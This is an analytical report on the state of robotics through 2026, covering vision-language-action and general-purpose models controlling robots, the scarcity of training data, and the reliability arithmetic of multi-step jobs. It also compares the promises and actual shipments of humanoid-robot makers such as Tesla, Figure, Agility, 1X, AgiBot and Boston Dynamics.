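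Brooks's objection is still useful for judging robots. Isaac 0 folds clothes in customers' homes, but a customer who expects it to work alone will be mistaken. Brooks also has a commercial interest in distinguishing robots that work alone from those that need remote staff. His company, Robust AI, sells mobile robots for warehouses and factories, and he says that, unlike Waymo's cars, they work without remote staff.

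### Legs, hands and working conditions

The survey suggests that forecasters are too pessimistic about legs and too optimistic about hands, but other cases do not fit this pattern. OpenAI's hand manipulated a block about five years before the roadmap's deadline. Brooks says nobody has demonstrated a robot getting around a cluttered home, a task that depends mostly on locomotion. He objects that the homes in humanoid companies' videos are film sets with wide, clear walkways and no people.

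The conditions of the task may matter more than the part of the body involved. Honor's robot reached the necessary speed earlier than forecast, on a course that the organisers had set aside for it. OpenAI's hand met part of its goal early, with a block that the company's researchers had chosen and placed in it. In homes and hospitals, where a robot has to cope with whatever it finds, progress was slower than the roadmap's forecast. These are only a few cases, and the care tasks are also harder because a mistake could injure someone.

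Parcel delivery shows how long it can take to get from a demonstration to regular use. In 2019 Ford and Agility Robotics filmed a two-legged robot getting out of a van and carrying a package to a front door. The route had a wide pavement, three steps and only one obstacle, an electric scooter. Seven years later, Brooks judged that the industry was not much closer to making even deliveries this simple in practice, let alone delivering in most city neighbourhoods.

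## Robots run by general-purpose models, 2022–2026

The care robots and household helpers that missed their target dates mostly ran on software that engineers had written or trained for one task at a time. Since 2022, researchers have increasingly started with AI models that already learned about objects and language from the internet, then trained them to move robots. This change is the strongest reason to think the failures of the 2010s are a poor guide to the next decade.

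### From camera images to movements

Google's RT-2, released in 2023, was the first vision-language-action model. Google took a model that could already interpret pictures and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). RT-2 took in a camera image and an instruction, and produced numbers for the position and rotation of the robot's gripper. The largest version had 55 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It needed four AI chips outside the robot and produced only one to three commands a second, too few for many tasks.

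Several of Google's robotics researchers then helped found Physical Intelligence, whose models are smaller and faster. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe how one of them controls a robot:

1. Cameras supply images, sensors supply the angle of each joint, and a person gives an instruction such as "put away the dishes".
2. The model produces the next small step in words, such as "pick up the plate".
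3. A smaller part of the network, the action expert, turns that step into a short sequence of movements. It starts with random numbers and refines them, much as Toyota's Diffusion Policy does.
4. The robot carries out some or all of the sequence, takes new images and repeats the process.

Producing several movements at once helps with RT-2's speed problem, because the robot can keep moving without running the whole network for every command.

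Let o be what the robot senses, ℓ the instruction, s the next step in words and a the sequence of movements. The model splits the problem into two probabilities:

π(a, s | o, ℓ) = π(a | o, s) × π(s | o, ℓ)

The last term is the chance of choosing step s, and the term before it is the chance of making movements a to carry out that step. Because the movements depend on the instruction only through s, engineers can improve the two parts separately, with different data. A person coaching a robot aloud provides examples of choosing steps, and an arm fixed to a laboratory bench provides examples of movement.

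As with RT-1, most of the robot training is imitation, which makes the model more likely to produce the movements a person made while teleoperating a robot.

The robots can then improve by practice, although many of their attempts fail. Google's SayCan team had trained its robots to imitate only the successes, but Physical Intelligence trained on failures too. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model trained on a mixture of good and bad attempts tends to learn an average of them. The team labelled attempts with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes, so that the model could learn the difference. Operators can then request a fast attempt with a high score and no mistakes.

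### What pretraining adds

Google trained its arm farm from scratch, and only to pick objects out of a bin. Nothing in the training data connected a mug with coffee or a dirty plate with a sink. A model pretrained on internet data has already learned such connections, so the robot data mainly has to teach it how to move.

RT-2 was a fairly clean test of this idea because its robot demonstrations were largely those Google had collected for RT-1. Google reported that success in unfamiliar situations rose from 32 percent with RT-1 to 62 percent with RT-2.

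Physical Intelligence went further by mixing data from many sources. In π0.5's first phase of training, 97.6 percent of the examples came from sources other than mobile robots doing housework, such as web images or other kinds of robot. Only about 400 hours of data came from mobile robots in real homes. Google's waste-sorting robots had used 9,527 hours for a single job, but this comparison understates how much robot data π0.5 used, because it also learned from other robots' recordings.

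Words and photographs contain little information about how things move, so some developers now pretrain on video. The resulting world-action models predict both the robot's next movement and what will happen to its surroundings. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) describes one with 7 billion parameters. Physical Intelligence combines the two approaches by pairing π0.7, a vision-language-action model, with a separate image model that can draw what the scene should look like after the next step. A picture of a neatly folded shirt, for example, gives the robot more information than the words "fold the shirt".

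### Tests in unfamiliar places

Black and colleagues used π0.5 to control robots that cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. The robots could put dishes in a sink, make a bed and hang up towels, and their jobs lasted 10 to 15 minutes. Earlier learned systems that worked in new places had mostly done tasks of under a minute, often with low success rates.

A year later, π0.7 folded a T-shirt on a type of robot that had never been trained to fold laundry. It did as well as expert operators did when they first tried the task with that robot. This is impressive evidence that skills can transfer between machines, but people get better with practice, so their first attempts are a low standard for a laundry business. The robot could also use an unfamiliar air fryer after a person coached it through the steps.

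In October 2026, Physical Intelligence began letting selected customers upload data from their own robots and adapt its models to their work. It does not yet offer a model that customers can use for any job without adapting it. The company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) includes a video, shown at twice real speed, from one of those customers, Actor, in Utah.

The most informative published result from homes comes from Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that Figure's Helix 2.5 model succeeded in 56 percent of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes. The jobs were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole job. Without Figure's data on human behaviour, the success rate was 9 percent, which suggests that such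 data can replace some of the expensive teleoperation.

By comparison, RT-1 followed 59 percent of single instructions in new kitchens or on unfamiliar surfaces in 2022. If one of Figure's jobs takes ten steps and the steps fail independently, a 56 percent success rate for the whole job implies a rate of about 94 percent per step. The tests differ in many ways, and Figure ran its own test, but robots seem to have become much better at working in new places.

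Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. It consists of three models. One plans, one turns images and instructions into movements, and one runs on the robot without an internet connection. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* describes a humanoid that picked up a watering can from a table, walked to shelves and bent down to put it in a green bin. Google's earlier robot models had mostly controlled only the upper body.

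Gemini Robotics 2 unscrewed a light bulb in 92 percent of attempts, but tied a rubbish bag in only 44 percent and sealed a ziplock bag in 40 percent. The robots also pause over movements that people make without thinking. Adapting to new machines is a relative strength, since engineers can fit the offline model to a new robot body with fewer than 200 examples, whereas RT-1 used about 175 demonstrations for each instruction on a single type of robot.

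Amazon reportedly uses a much larger model, with 62 billion parameters, on about 500 robots. Amazon's own warehouses would be a harder test than a laboratory benchmark, but 500 robots are only about 0.05 percent of its fleet. The number of robots may also fall quickly, as it did with Blue Jay, although Greenawalt reports that Amazon expected to reuse Blue Jay's underlying technology.

### A general model takes the controls

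OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 as a general-purpose model for work on computers. People soon found that it could control robots, although OpenAI had not trained it specifically for them. Earlier language models had usually chosen steps for other software to carry out, as in SayCan. Astra could use camera images to specify where the gripper should go, and conventional software then worked out the joint angles. An OpenAI employee used it to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm, and its painting improved over five attempts.

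Astra was much less reliable when a task required precision. In one test on a real robot arm, it put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two, according to 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026). It was also too slow for movements that need constant correction. When it directly controlled a four-legged robot's walking, at 50 commands a second, the robot kept going for only five seconds.

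Two months later, a newer version did much better on Ember-0, a test run by the robotics company XDOF in which two-armed robots attempt 16 real tasks 30 times each. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that the average success rate rose from 19.6 percent with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2 percent with GPT-6.2 Astra. That is an increase from roughly 94 to 198 successes in 480 attempts, far too large to be chance. The new version also spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

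General models can also write programs for a robot, so they don't have to plan every movement while it is working. Nvidia's ASPIRE software records what the robot saw, where it tried to grasp and what it hit. After a failure, a model uses that record to find the fault and change the program, then saves whatever works for later tasks. With GPT-6 Astra, ASPIRE completed 99 percent of 80 tasks in the simulated benchmark LIBERO-Pro, according to 量子位's *英伟达开源机器人Harness！接入GPT-6 Astra一夜刷爆所有基准* (2026).

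A separate simulated test was much harder. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave models control of a humanoid with three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts and could keep only its notes and code. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. It succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But across all models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

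| System | Test | Setting | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helix 2.5 | Whole household jobs | 30 unfamiliar homes | 56% |
| Gemini Robotics 2 | Unscrewing a light bulb | Real robot | 92% |
| Gemini Robotics 2 | Sealing a ziplock bag | Real robot | 40% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Putting a block in a bowl, 20 attempts | Real robot | 95% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Fitting a puzzle piece, 20 attempts | Real robot | 10% |
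| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16 two-armed tasks, 30 attempts each | Real robots | 41% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 10 humanoid tasks, 10 attempts each | Simulation | 61% |
| GPT-6 Astra with ASPIRE | 80 manipulation tasks | Simulation | 99% |

Success rates depend so heavily on the task that no single rate measures how capable robots are. Changes in success rates on a fixed set of tasks are more informative. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the share of tasks in five benchmarks that the best model completes at least 80 percent of the time. That share rose from 17 to 25 percent in the year to August 2026, then to 43 percent in the next three months.

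Playground also reports that relative capability increased more than ninefold in those three months. This figure refers to the odds of one model beating another. If a model's odds of beating a rival rise from even to nine to one, it wins 90 percent of comparisons instead of 50 percent, but it may still fail at most of the tasks.

Playground predicts that, if the recent pace continues, the best system will complete 90 percent of the most difficult tasks on one major benchmark for real robots within a year, with each task taking minutes and costing roughly $12. The forecast is useful because anyone can check it in November 2027. But it extrapolates from only three months of progress, and Waymo's rapid growth lasted much longer before it slowed.

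### OpenAI's second robotics team

OpenAI rebuilt its robotics team in 2024, four years after closing the first one. It also partnered with Figure until February 2025, when Figure decided to develop its own AI. OpenAI then expanded its own work, and by January 2026 about 100 people were collecting robot data in shifts at a San Francisco laboratory, according to 凤凰网科技's *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026). In early June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly announced the group as OpenAI Robotics and advertised 19 jobs.

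OpenAI had disbanded its separate robotics team by mid-November. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, reported on 13 November that the researchers had joined OpenAI's main research group and the hardware staff had moved to the product division. The decision was so recent that OpenAI still had a reserved but empty booth at a robotics conference in Austin that week.

OpenAI presented the reorganisation as progress. At the start of the year, its researchers had expected to base robot control on video models such as Sora, but Astra then showed that a general-purpose model could do some of the work directly. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought OpenAI now regarded robotics as "no longer a special problem". Software companies had already concluded much the same about coding and legal work, where specialised tools often run on general models.

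An Nvidia study supports this reading. On RoboLab-120, a simulated manipulation benchmark, Astra succeeded 74.8 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for specialised robot models. According to 宋 (2026), in *OpenAI撤销机器人团队*, Astra needed Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to reach that score, but still scored 66.3 percent without it, well above the specialised models. If general models improve faster than specialised ones, separating roboticists from the people who build general models would slow the roboticists down.

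Closing the separate team can also be read as a retreat to save money. OpenAI had reportedly lost $10.9 billion from operations in its latest quarter and was preparing for a possible stock market listing. Altman had told staff to abandon "side quests", and the company had already dropped Sora. Telling investors that another model was better would also be more attractive than telling them OpenAI could not afford the work. The timing casts some doubt on OpenAI's explanation, because it was still offering robotics researchers salaries of up to $500,000 in September, the month Astra came out.

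Both motives were probably present. A company under pressure to cut costs has more reason to adopt a cheaper method as soon as one appears. But the evidence for the technical reason is much stronger than it would have been in 2020, when OpenAI closed its first robotics team. Astra's results suggest that Wojciech Zaremba, who led that team, was right to favour pretraining on existing data, so leaving robotics may have helped OpenAI make progress in it later.

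The best sign of OpenAI's commitment will be whether it keeps the expensive data laboratory, hardware staff and robot. OpenAI still says it is developing a humanoid, and Altman is aiming for a first public demonstration in 2027. A convincing demonstration by the end of that year would be evidence against a retreat, but it would not show that the robot could do paid work.

### Is there enough data?

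Yao Maoqing, an executive at the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, said at an event in July 2026 that robot data might be at least 10,000 times scarcer than the data used to train leading language models. He estimated that robots may need about 100 million hours of data before they can do common tasks out of the box, according to 董 in *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年！*. Speakers at the event expected robotics to have a breakthrough equivalent to ChatGPT's in two to five years, between July 2028 and July 2031.

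If each of OpenAI's 100 data workers recorded 2,000 hours a year, they would need 500 years to record a hundred million hours. At the same rate, 50,000 people could do it in one year. If they earned the $60,000 a year assumed earlier for RT-1's operators, their wages would total $3 billion, less than a third of what OpenAI reportedly lost in a single quarter. The robots would cost extra, and the recordings would have to be varied enough to be useful. The data shortage is therefore serious, but a rich company could afford to reduce it.

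Companies could collect training data more cheaply by selling robots, but customers will not buy robots trained on too little data to be useful. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) points out that carmakers never faced this problem, because people bought and drove cars long before cars could drive themselves. Dream Labs, a start-up that sells access to a world-action model, thinks that cheaper hardware and models that work on unfamiliar robots can now solve it. A capable pair of robot arms can cost as little as $2,000.

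Developers also use simulation to produce training data for more delicate work. Docca (2026), in *Practice Makes Precise*, reports that researchers are training robots in simulation to align gears, connect cables and assemble small components. Docca works for Nvidia, which sells the chips and software for this. General models could also reduce the manual work of building each simulation, which had limited OpenAI's first team. In one demonstration, Astra used recordings of a real robot to calibrate the cameras, reconstruct the scene and estimate its physical properties, producing a simulation in which the robot could practise.

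Astra can do some manipulation without a large set of robot examples, which is the strongest reply to the data objection, but data from particular workplaces is still needed. Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, notes that companies with robots on factory floors collect information about those sites that general datasets cannot reproduce. *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains* (O'Shei, 2026) adds that a model in a distant data centre is a poor choice for fast control because the connection may be slow or fail. A large model could plan while a smaller one on the robot controls its movements. In one experiment, Astra and π0.5 together completed 48 percent of a set of gripper tasks (Le Fil Robotique, *Exploration systématique des capacités de GPT-6 Astra comme politiques incarnées*, 2026).

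### Can hands learn without touch?

In a 2025 essay, Rodney Brooks argued that the industry is collecting the wrong data, and that humanoid robots will not learn dexterity from videos of people or from teleoperation that doesn't record touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, and people with numbed fingertips struggle to light a match even though they can see it. Brooks added that AI learned to recognise speech and images from data that engineers had spent decades learning how to capture, and that nobody has comparable experience capturing touch data.

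People who control robots remotely often feel nothing through the controls, yet they can make the robots fold shirts or operate power drills, so some useful manipulation doesn't require touch. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 makes espresso and peels vegetables using camera images and joint positions. The joint positions give some indirect information about contact, since a finger that stops early has probably hit something.

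The tasks that are still difficult for robots fit Brooks's argument fairly well. To seal a bag or press a puzzle piece into place, a robot must adjust its force slightly, often while its fingers hide the object from the camera. But slow control or a lack of suitable examples could cause the same failures. Playground found no measurable progress on precision tasks in the year to August 2026, then a 21-fold increase in the best model's odds over three months. Such a large gain from new models suggests that missing touch sensors were not the only obstacle.

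A better test would compare the same hand and model with and without touch sensors. If touch made a large difference, Brooks would be right about what current robots lack, but companies could respond by adding sensors and collecting new data. His argument therefore gives more reason to doubt the humanoids now on sale than to doubt that robots will ever have skilful hands.

### From most of the time to nearly always

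A robot that succeeds in most trials may still be useless to a paying customer. Suppose a job has ten steps and the robot completes each one 99 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, it will finish the job about 90 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰). At 50 jobs a day, it would fail about five, and someone would have to stay close enough to help. To finish 99 percent of its jobs, it would need to complete each step about 99.9 percent of the time.

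A robot does much better if it can notice a mistake and try again. With a second attempt at each step, also 99 percent reliable, its chance of failing a step falls to 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, and it finishes 99.9 percent of its jobs. Learning to recover may therefore help more than learning a slightly better grasp. But a second attempt doesn't help once the robot has broken a plate, and it may fail for the same reason as the first.

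Fast factory work leaves even less room for error. A robot that repeats a task every ten seconds with 99 percent success will fail about once every 17 minutes. At 99.99 percent, it will fail about once every 28 hours of work. AgiBot says its robots have reached 99.99 percent on an electronics production line, where they can repeat a limited set of movements in a prepared space. Yao hopes that robots following open-ended instructions in unfamiliar places will reach a basic success rate of only 70 to 80 percent on common tasks, once the industry has collected its 100 million hours of data.

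## Humanoid robot companies: promises, deliveries and closures, 2021–2026

Humanoid robots are already selling in large numbers, though they still fail at many jobs. Companies shipped more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures in Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). That is more than all the Pepper robots SoftBank made. Nearly all of the 2026 shipments came from China, and most buyers wanted the robots for shows, research or recording training data. Tesla, which has made the boldest forecasts, has not yet delivered a humanoid to an outside customer.

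### Tesla's Optimus

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, announced a humanoid robot in August 2021. A person in a tight suit stood in for it on stage. The robot, later named Optimus, was meant to do dangerous, boring and repetitive work. Fortune (2022) reported that it could go on sale as early as 2023.

Deadlines in the table follow the same rule as those for self-driving cars.

| Date | Promise | Outcome | Slip ratio |
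|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | A prototype in 2022 | Shown on 30 September 2022 | 0.8 |
| August 2021 | On sale as early as 2023 | Not yet on sale | At least 2.2 |
| April 2024 | Working in Tesla's factories by the end of 2024 | No material use by January 2026 | At least 2.6 |
| April 2024 | Deliveries to other companies begin in 2025 | Now expected around the end of 2027 | At least 1.5 |
| July 2024 | "Hopefully, high production for other companies in 2026" | Almost certain to miss | Open until 31 December |
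| January 2025 | Several thousand built in 2025 and doing useful things by the end of the year | Roughly 800 to 1,000 built, with no material use | At least 1.1 |
| 2025 | A million robots a year within five years | Production has just begun | Open until 2030 |

Morris (2024) reports the promises of April and July 2024. Tesla delivered only the prototype on time. The *Tesla Optimus Claim Verification Tracker*, published by New Market Pitch, which sells market research, covers 11 promises about Optimus and also lists only the prototype promise as clearly kept.

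If Tesla starts outside deliveries at the end of 2027, the slip ratio will be 2.7 measured from 2021 and 2.2 measured from April 2024. Both are close to the median of at least 2.1 for self-driving cars. The projected wait for a first sale only halved in five years, from at most 28 months in August 2021 to about 14 months in October 2026.

Musk was more realistic when he showed the prototype in 2022, saying that Tesla might be ready to take orders in three to five years at a price below $20,000. Deliveries at the end of 2027 would come only three months after that range ends. By 2024 the expected price had risen to between $20,000 and $30,000, according to Digital Trends' *Musk doubles down on promises for Optimus humanoid robots*. Neither price forecast can be scored until Tesla sells a robot.

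Tesla aimed to build 5,000 robots in 2025, according to Quartz. Fast Company Middle East relays another outlet's report, in which two people in the supply chain said that the company had bought parts for only 1,200 and built close to 1,000 before it halted production. Robotics and Automation News (2026) puts Tesla's share of the world total in Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* at nearly 5 percent, or just under 800 robots. These figures suggest that Tesla built about 16 to 20 percent of its target.

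Some of the causes had little to do with what robots can do. In April 2025 China restricted exports of the rare-earth magnets that Optimus's motors need, and in June the head of the programme, Milan Kovac, left. But Verdict also reports that human-like dexterity was a major engineering problem. In January 2026 Musk told investors that Optimus was "not in usage in our factories in a material way" (Electrek, 2026). That month he also warned that early production would be very slow (Fortune, 2026).

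### Production begins at Fremont

On 21 October 2026 Tesla announced that it had started making Optimus at its factory in Fremont, California, in the space where it used to build the Model S and Model X. It called these its first production-quality robots, according to 胡 (2026), in *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表*. The line is designed to make a million robots a year, or about 20,000 a week. At that rate, it would match the world's humanoid shipments from January to September 2026 in less than two weeks.

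Musk said it would take at least a year to reach that rate. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) reports that Tesla did not disclose how many robots it had made or how many orders it had, and that Musk told investors not to expect large sales in 2027. In December he suggested that large-scale production could come around the fourth quarter of 2027 (EconoTimes, *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*, 2026).

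Musk gave technical reasons for the delay. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that he wants better AI and a robot that does not wear out after a month of use. A Tesla engineer said that the hand was one of the hardest parts to design and that the custom gears were not yet reliable enough. Because a robot's skin does not heal, its fingers have to be tough enough to survive constant rubbing but soft enough to hold delicate things.

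This is good evidence about the state of robot hands, because Tesla has strong commercial reasons to play the problem down. Tesla also still has the money and interest to keep working on it. Its research spending in the third quarter rose about 69 percent from a year earlier to $2.76 billion, even though its operating profit fell 56 percent.

Tesla also lacks data. Its cars record their owners' driving, but no comparable fleet of robots exists, so the company plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots to practise in what it calls the Optimus Academy. At 20 hours a day per robot, the academy would take about 8 to 16 months to record 100 million hours, the amount AgiBot's Yao Maoqing thinks robots need for common tasks. But Google's SayCan team found that practice is less useful than demonstrations when most attempts fail, and hands that wear out in a month would make the academy very expensive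 to run.

### Figure, 1X and Agility

Other American companies have also shipped few robots. The research firm Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, more than 97 percent of them from Chinese makers, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. Non-Chinese makers therefore shipped fewer than about 570 in total. The count may leave out robots that a company keeps for its own use.

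In early 2025 Figure's founder, Brett Adcock, spoke of shipping 100,000 robots over four years, and that March the company announced a factory line able to build up to 12,000 a year. To ship 100,000 by early 2029, Figure would have to average 25,000 a year. It cannot have shipped more than a few hundred in the first half of 2026.

Its best-known customer is BMW, whose plant in South Carolina used Figure's robots to load sheet-metal parts for welding. New Market Pitch's *Tesla Optimus Deployment Tracker (2026)* (2026) reports that they worked more than 1,250 hours on a line that made 30,000 cars, or about one car every two and a half minutes. The robots therefore kept up with a production line, which no robot from Google's 2013 purchases had done. But 1,250 hours is about seven months of full-time work for one person. Figure retired that model in November 2025, so this was a long and fairly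 successful paid trial rather than sustained outside use.

Agility Robotics, which sought a stock market listing in 2026, has stronger evidence of sustained use by an outside customer. Its two-legged robot, Digit, works in a Georgia warehouse for the logistics company GXO, lifting plastic boxes off wheeled robots and putting them on a conveyor belt. GXO pays for the service under a multi-year contract that began in June 2024. By November 2025 Digit had moved more than 100,000 boxes there, or about 270 per working day of the contract. A person moving one box every 15 seconds would move 270 boxes in a little over an hour.

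Digit has a paying customer and a job, but it does only a little of the work. The job is also narrow, like those that made earlier robots succeed, since the boxes have standard shapes and people stay out of the area. In 2023 Agility announced a factory in Oregon that could eventually make 10,000 robots a year. Even if Agility had made every humanoid shipped from outside China in the first half of 2026, it would have used about a ninth of that capacity.

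1X, a company with Norwegian roots, is trying the harder market of private homes. In March 2025 it said it would test its robot, NEO, in a few hundred to a few thousand homes by the end of the year. That October it began taking orders at $20,000, or $499 a month, and promised the first deliveries for 2026. When NEO cannot do a chore on its own, a 1X employee can control it remotely if the customer agrees.

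The promise is therefore easy to keep as worded, because a NEO that arrives before 31 December counts as delivered even if it relies on a remote operator for half its chores. A customer who expected a robot to do the housework alone would not count it as delivered, and Rodney Brooks makes a similar objection about Waymo's cars. 1X gave no date for a NEO that needs no operator.

### Who ships the most humanoids

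The first-half figures below come from Counterpoint Research (2026). The third-quarter figures are estimates calculated from Infox.ru's reported market shares and a total of 16,000.

| Maker | January–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 9,700 | About 4,600 |
| Unitree | Over 7,000 | About 4,200 |
| UBTech | About 1,000 | About 3,200 |
| Galbot | Over 1,100 | About 800 |
| Booster Robotics | Not in the top five | About 850 |
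| Leju Robotics | 650 | Not in the top five |
| All makers | Over 22,000 | Over 16,000 |

AgiBot's shipments were flat, and UBTech provided much of the growth. UBTech first told investors to expect 2,000 to 3,000 of its Walker S factory robots in 2026, then raised that to 5,000. By September it had shipped about 4,200 humanoids of all kinds, but its third-quarter surge came largely from a new lifelike series designed to interact with visitors. It could easily ship 5,000 humanoids in 2026 and still miss its target for factory robots.

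Total shipments of humanoid robots are uncertain. For the first half of 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports estimates of 22,000 from Counterpoint and 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global, along with a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese makers alone shipped over 30,000. Estimates for 2025 range from about 13,000 by the research firm Omdia, cited in *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (Ngo, 2026), to more than 18,000 by IDC (2026). All the firms agree that shipments have grown several-fold in a year.

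### What the robots are for

According to Counterpoint, more than 60 percent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went into entertainment, research or data production. Another 19 percent served or guided visitors. Only 13 percent went to manufacturing and 5 percent to warehouses, together about 4,000 robots.

Entertainment is paid work, and China has a busy market in renting robots for performances. But dancing doesn't require a robot to pick anything up, and customers are paying partly for novelty. Pepper's business customers mostly lost interest by the end of their three-year contracts, and few of today's humanoids have worked for even two years.

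Research laboratories are steadier customers. They kept using PR2, Baxter and Nao for years, and they now use Unitree's small G1 in much the same way. Their purchases show that a robot is cheap and easy to program, but they don't show that it can do a job.

Centres that record training data are a new source of demand for humanoid robots. This demand is partly circular, because the centres buy robots to find out how to make robots useful. Sales could grow much larger if the training works, but the centres will have no reason to buy more robots if it does not.

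Growth in humanoid robot shipments in the third quarter of 2026 came mainly from shops, theme parks and public places, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). Chimelong, a Chinese theme park company, may have nearly 1,000 AgiBot robots by the end of the year. Robots in these places do work similar to Pepper's, though they move far better than Pepper did.

Galbot's robots fetch medicines in pharmacies in a project with the delivery company Meituan, which has moved from a pilot to regular operation. The robots mostly handle small boxes on shelves arranged for them. AgiBot has put groups of its G2 robots on lines that make consumer electronics and car parts. These cases come closest to sustained outside use of a humanoid's hands, but they are still exceptions. Ethan Qi, an associate director at Counterpoint, says that humanoids in factories and warehouses are mainly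 there as experiments.

TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) could give a very different impression, since it puts industrial and commercial uses above 70 percent. Most of the difference is probably because "commercial" can include a robot hired to dance at a shopping centre.

Factory work looks a little more important when measured by revenue. Manufacturing accounted for 17 percent of humanoid revenue in 2025 and logistics for 6 percent, compared with 26 percent for entertainment and 22 percent for data production, according to Counterpoint Research's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots*. Factory robots are usually bigger and more expensive than entertainment robots.

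### Forecasts of the boom

Some analysts underestimated how many humanoid robots would be built. In April 2026, TrendForce's *China’s Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026* (2026) predicted that Chinese output would grow by up to 94 percent that year. Based on Counterpoint's count for 2025, that would be at most about 31,000 robots. Chinese makers had probably passed that number by September.

Counterpoint's forecasts show that an analyst can be right about how many robots will be installed and wrong about their uses. In January it expected total installations to exceed 100,000 by 2027. That looks likely, with 16,000 installed in 2025 and probably more than 50,000 in 2026. It also expected logistics, manufacturing and carmaking to take 72 percent of the robots installed in 2027. Factories and warehouses took 18 percent in the first half of 2026, so their share would have to quadruple within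 about a year. By August Counterpoint was allowing five years for service and industrial work to overtake shows, research and data.

IDC forecasts more than 510,000 humanoid robot shipments in 2030. To reach that from 50,000 in 2026, shipments would have to grow by nearly 80 percent a year. That is well below the current growth rate, but shows and laboratories could hardly use half a million new robots a year. The forecast therefore depends on factory and service work that robots mostly cannot do yet.

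### Boston Dynamics under Hyundai

Hyundai has owned Boston Dynamics for more than five years, longer than Google or SoftBank did. In that time Boston Dynamics added Stretch, a wheeled robot whose single arm unloads boxes from trucks with suction cups. The logistics group DHL began using Stretch in 2023 and agreed in 2025 to take 1,000 more. An outside customer has thus made sustained use of a robot that manipulates objects, though only for one job.

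Atlas is a humanoid meant to do many jobs. Boston Dynamics replaced its hydraulic version with an electric one in 2024 and presented a production model in January 2026. Pearl (2026), in *Amid Its Big Humanoid Robot Rollout*, reports a plan to manufacture 30,000 humanoids by 2028, of which 25,000 would work in Hyundai and Kia car factories. Hyundai expects Atlas to start putting parts in order for the assembly line in 2028 and to progress to assembling components by 2030.

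In May 2026 the news site Semafor reported that Boston Dynamics was making four Atlas robots a month. At that rate, the planned 30,000 would take 625 years. Production has to start slowly, so this does not prove that the plan will fail, but the company has about two years to reach a level of output that no American maker of humanoid robots has reached.

The plan also assumes a steep fall in cost. Estimates in the Korea Herald put the cost of building one Atlas at $130,000 to $140,000, falling to $30,000 once the company has made 50,000. If the higher cost applies to roughly the first hundred robots, the cost per robot would have to fall by about 15 percent each time total production doubles. Manufacturers of other complex products have often achieved that, so the assumption about production volume is more doubtful than the assumption about cost.

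Hyundai has an advantage that Google lacked, because it owns factories with work for the robots to do. Amazon's success with Kiva's robots shows how much an owner can help when it needs the robots itself. But a sale to the parent company is weak evidence that the robots are useful, since Hyundai may keep them for strategic reasons even if they cost more than people. Sales of the 5,000 robots meant for other buyers will be a better test.

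The company has also lost its chief executive, Robert Playter, who resigned early in 2026, and several other executives. Rohit Prasad, who had led AI at Amazon, took over on 7 October. Google's robotics division lost its leader at a similar stage, before it had a product, but Hyundai's plan specifies a customer, a first task and a date, which Google's never did.

### SoftBank, ABB and Intrinsic

SoftBank returned to robotics in October 2025, when it agreed to buy the robotics division of the Swiss company ABB for $5.375 billion. ABB Robotics makes factory arms and has about 7,000 employees. The agreed price was a little over twice the division's 2024 sales of about $2.3 billion. SoftBank was paying for an existing business, whereas Hyundai had valued Boston Dynamics at several hundred times its last published sales in the hope of future growth.

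Chinese regulators have blocked SoftBank's purchase of ABB Robotics. *Chinese regulators block SoftBank's $5.4B acquisition of ABB Robotics* (Wessling, 2026) reports that they were worried about companies sending robotics data abroad to train AI models. Feared or actual government objections had already stopped the sales of Rethink Robotics and iRobot. These failed deals are not evidence about the robots themselves, but the Chinese decision suggests that governments now consider data from working robots valuable.

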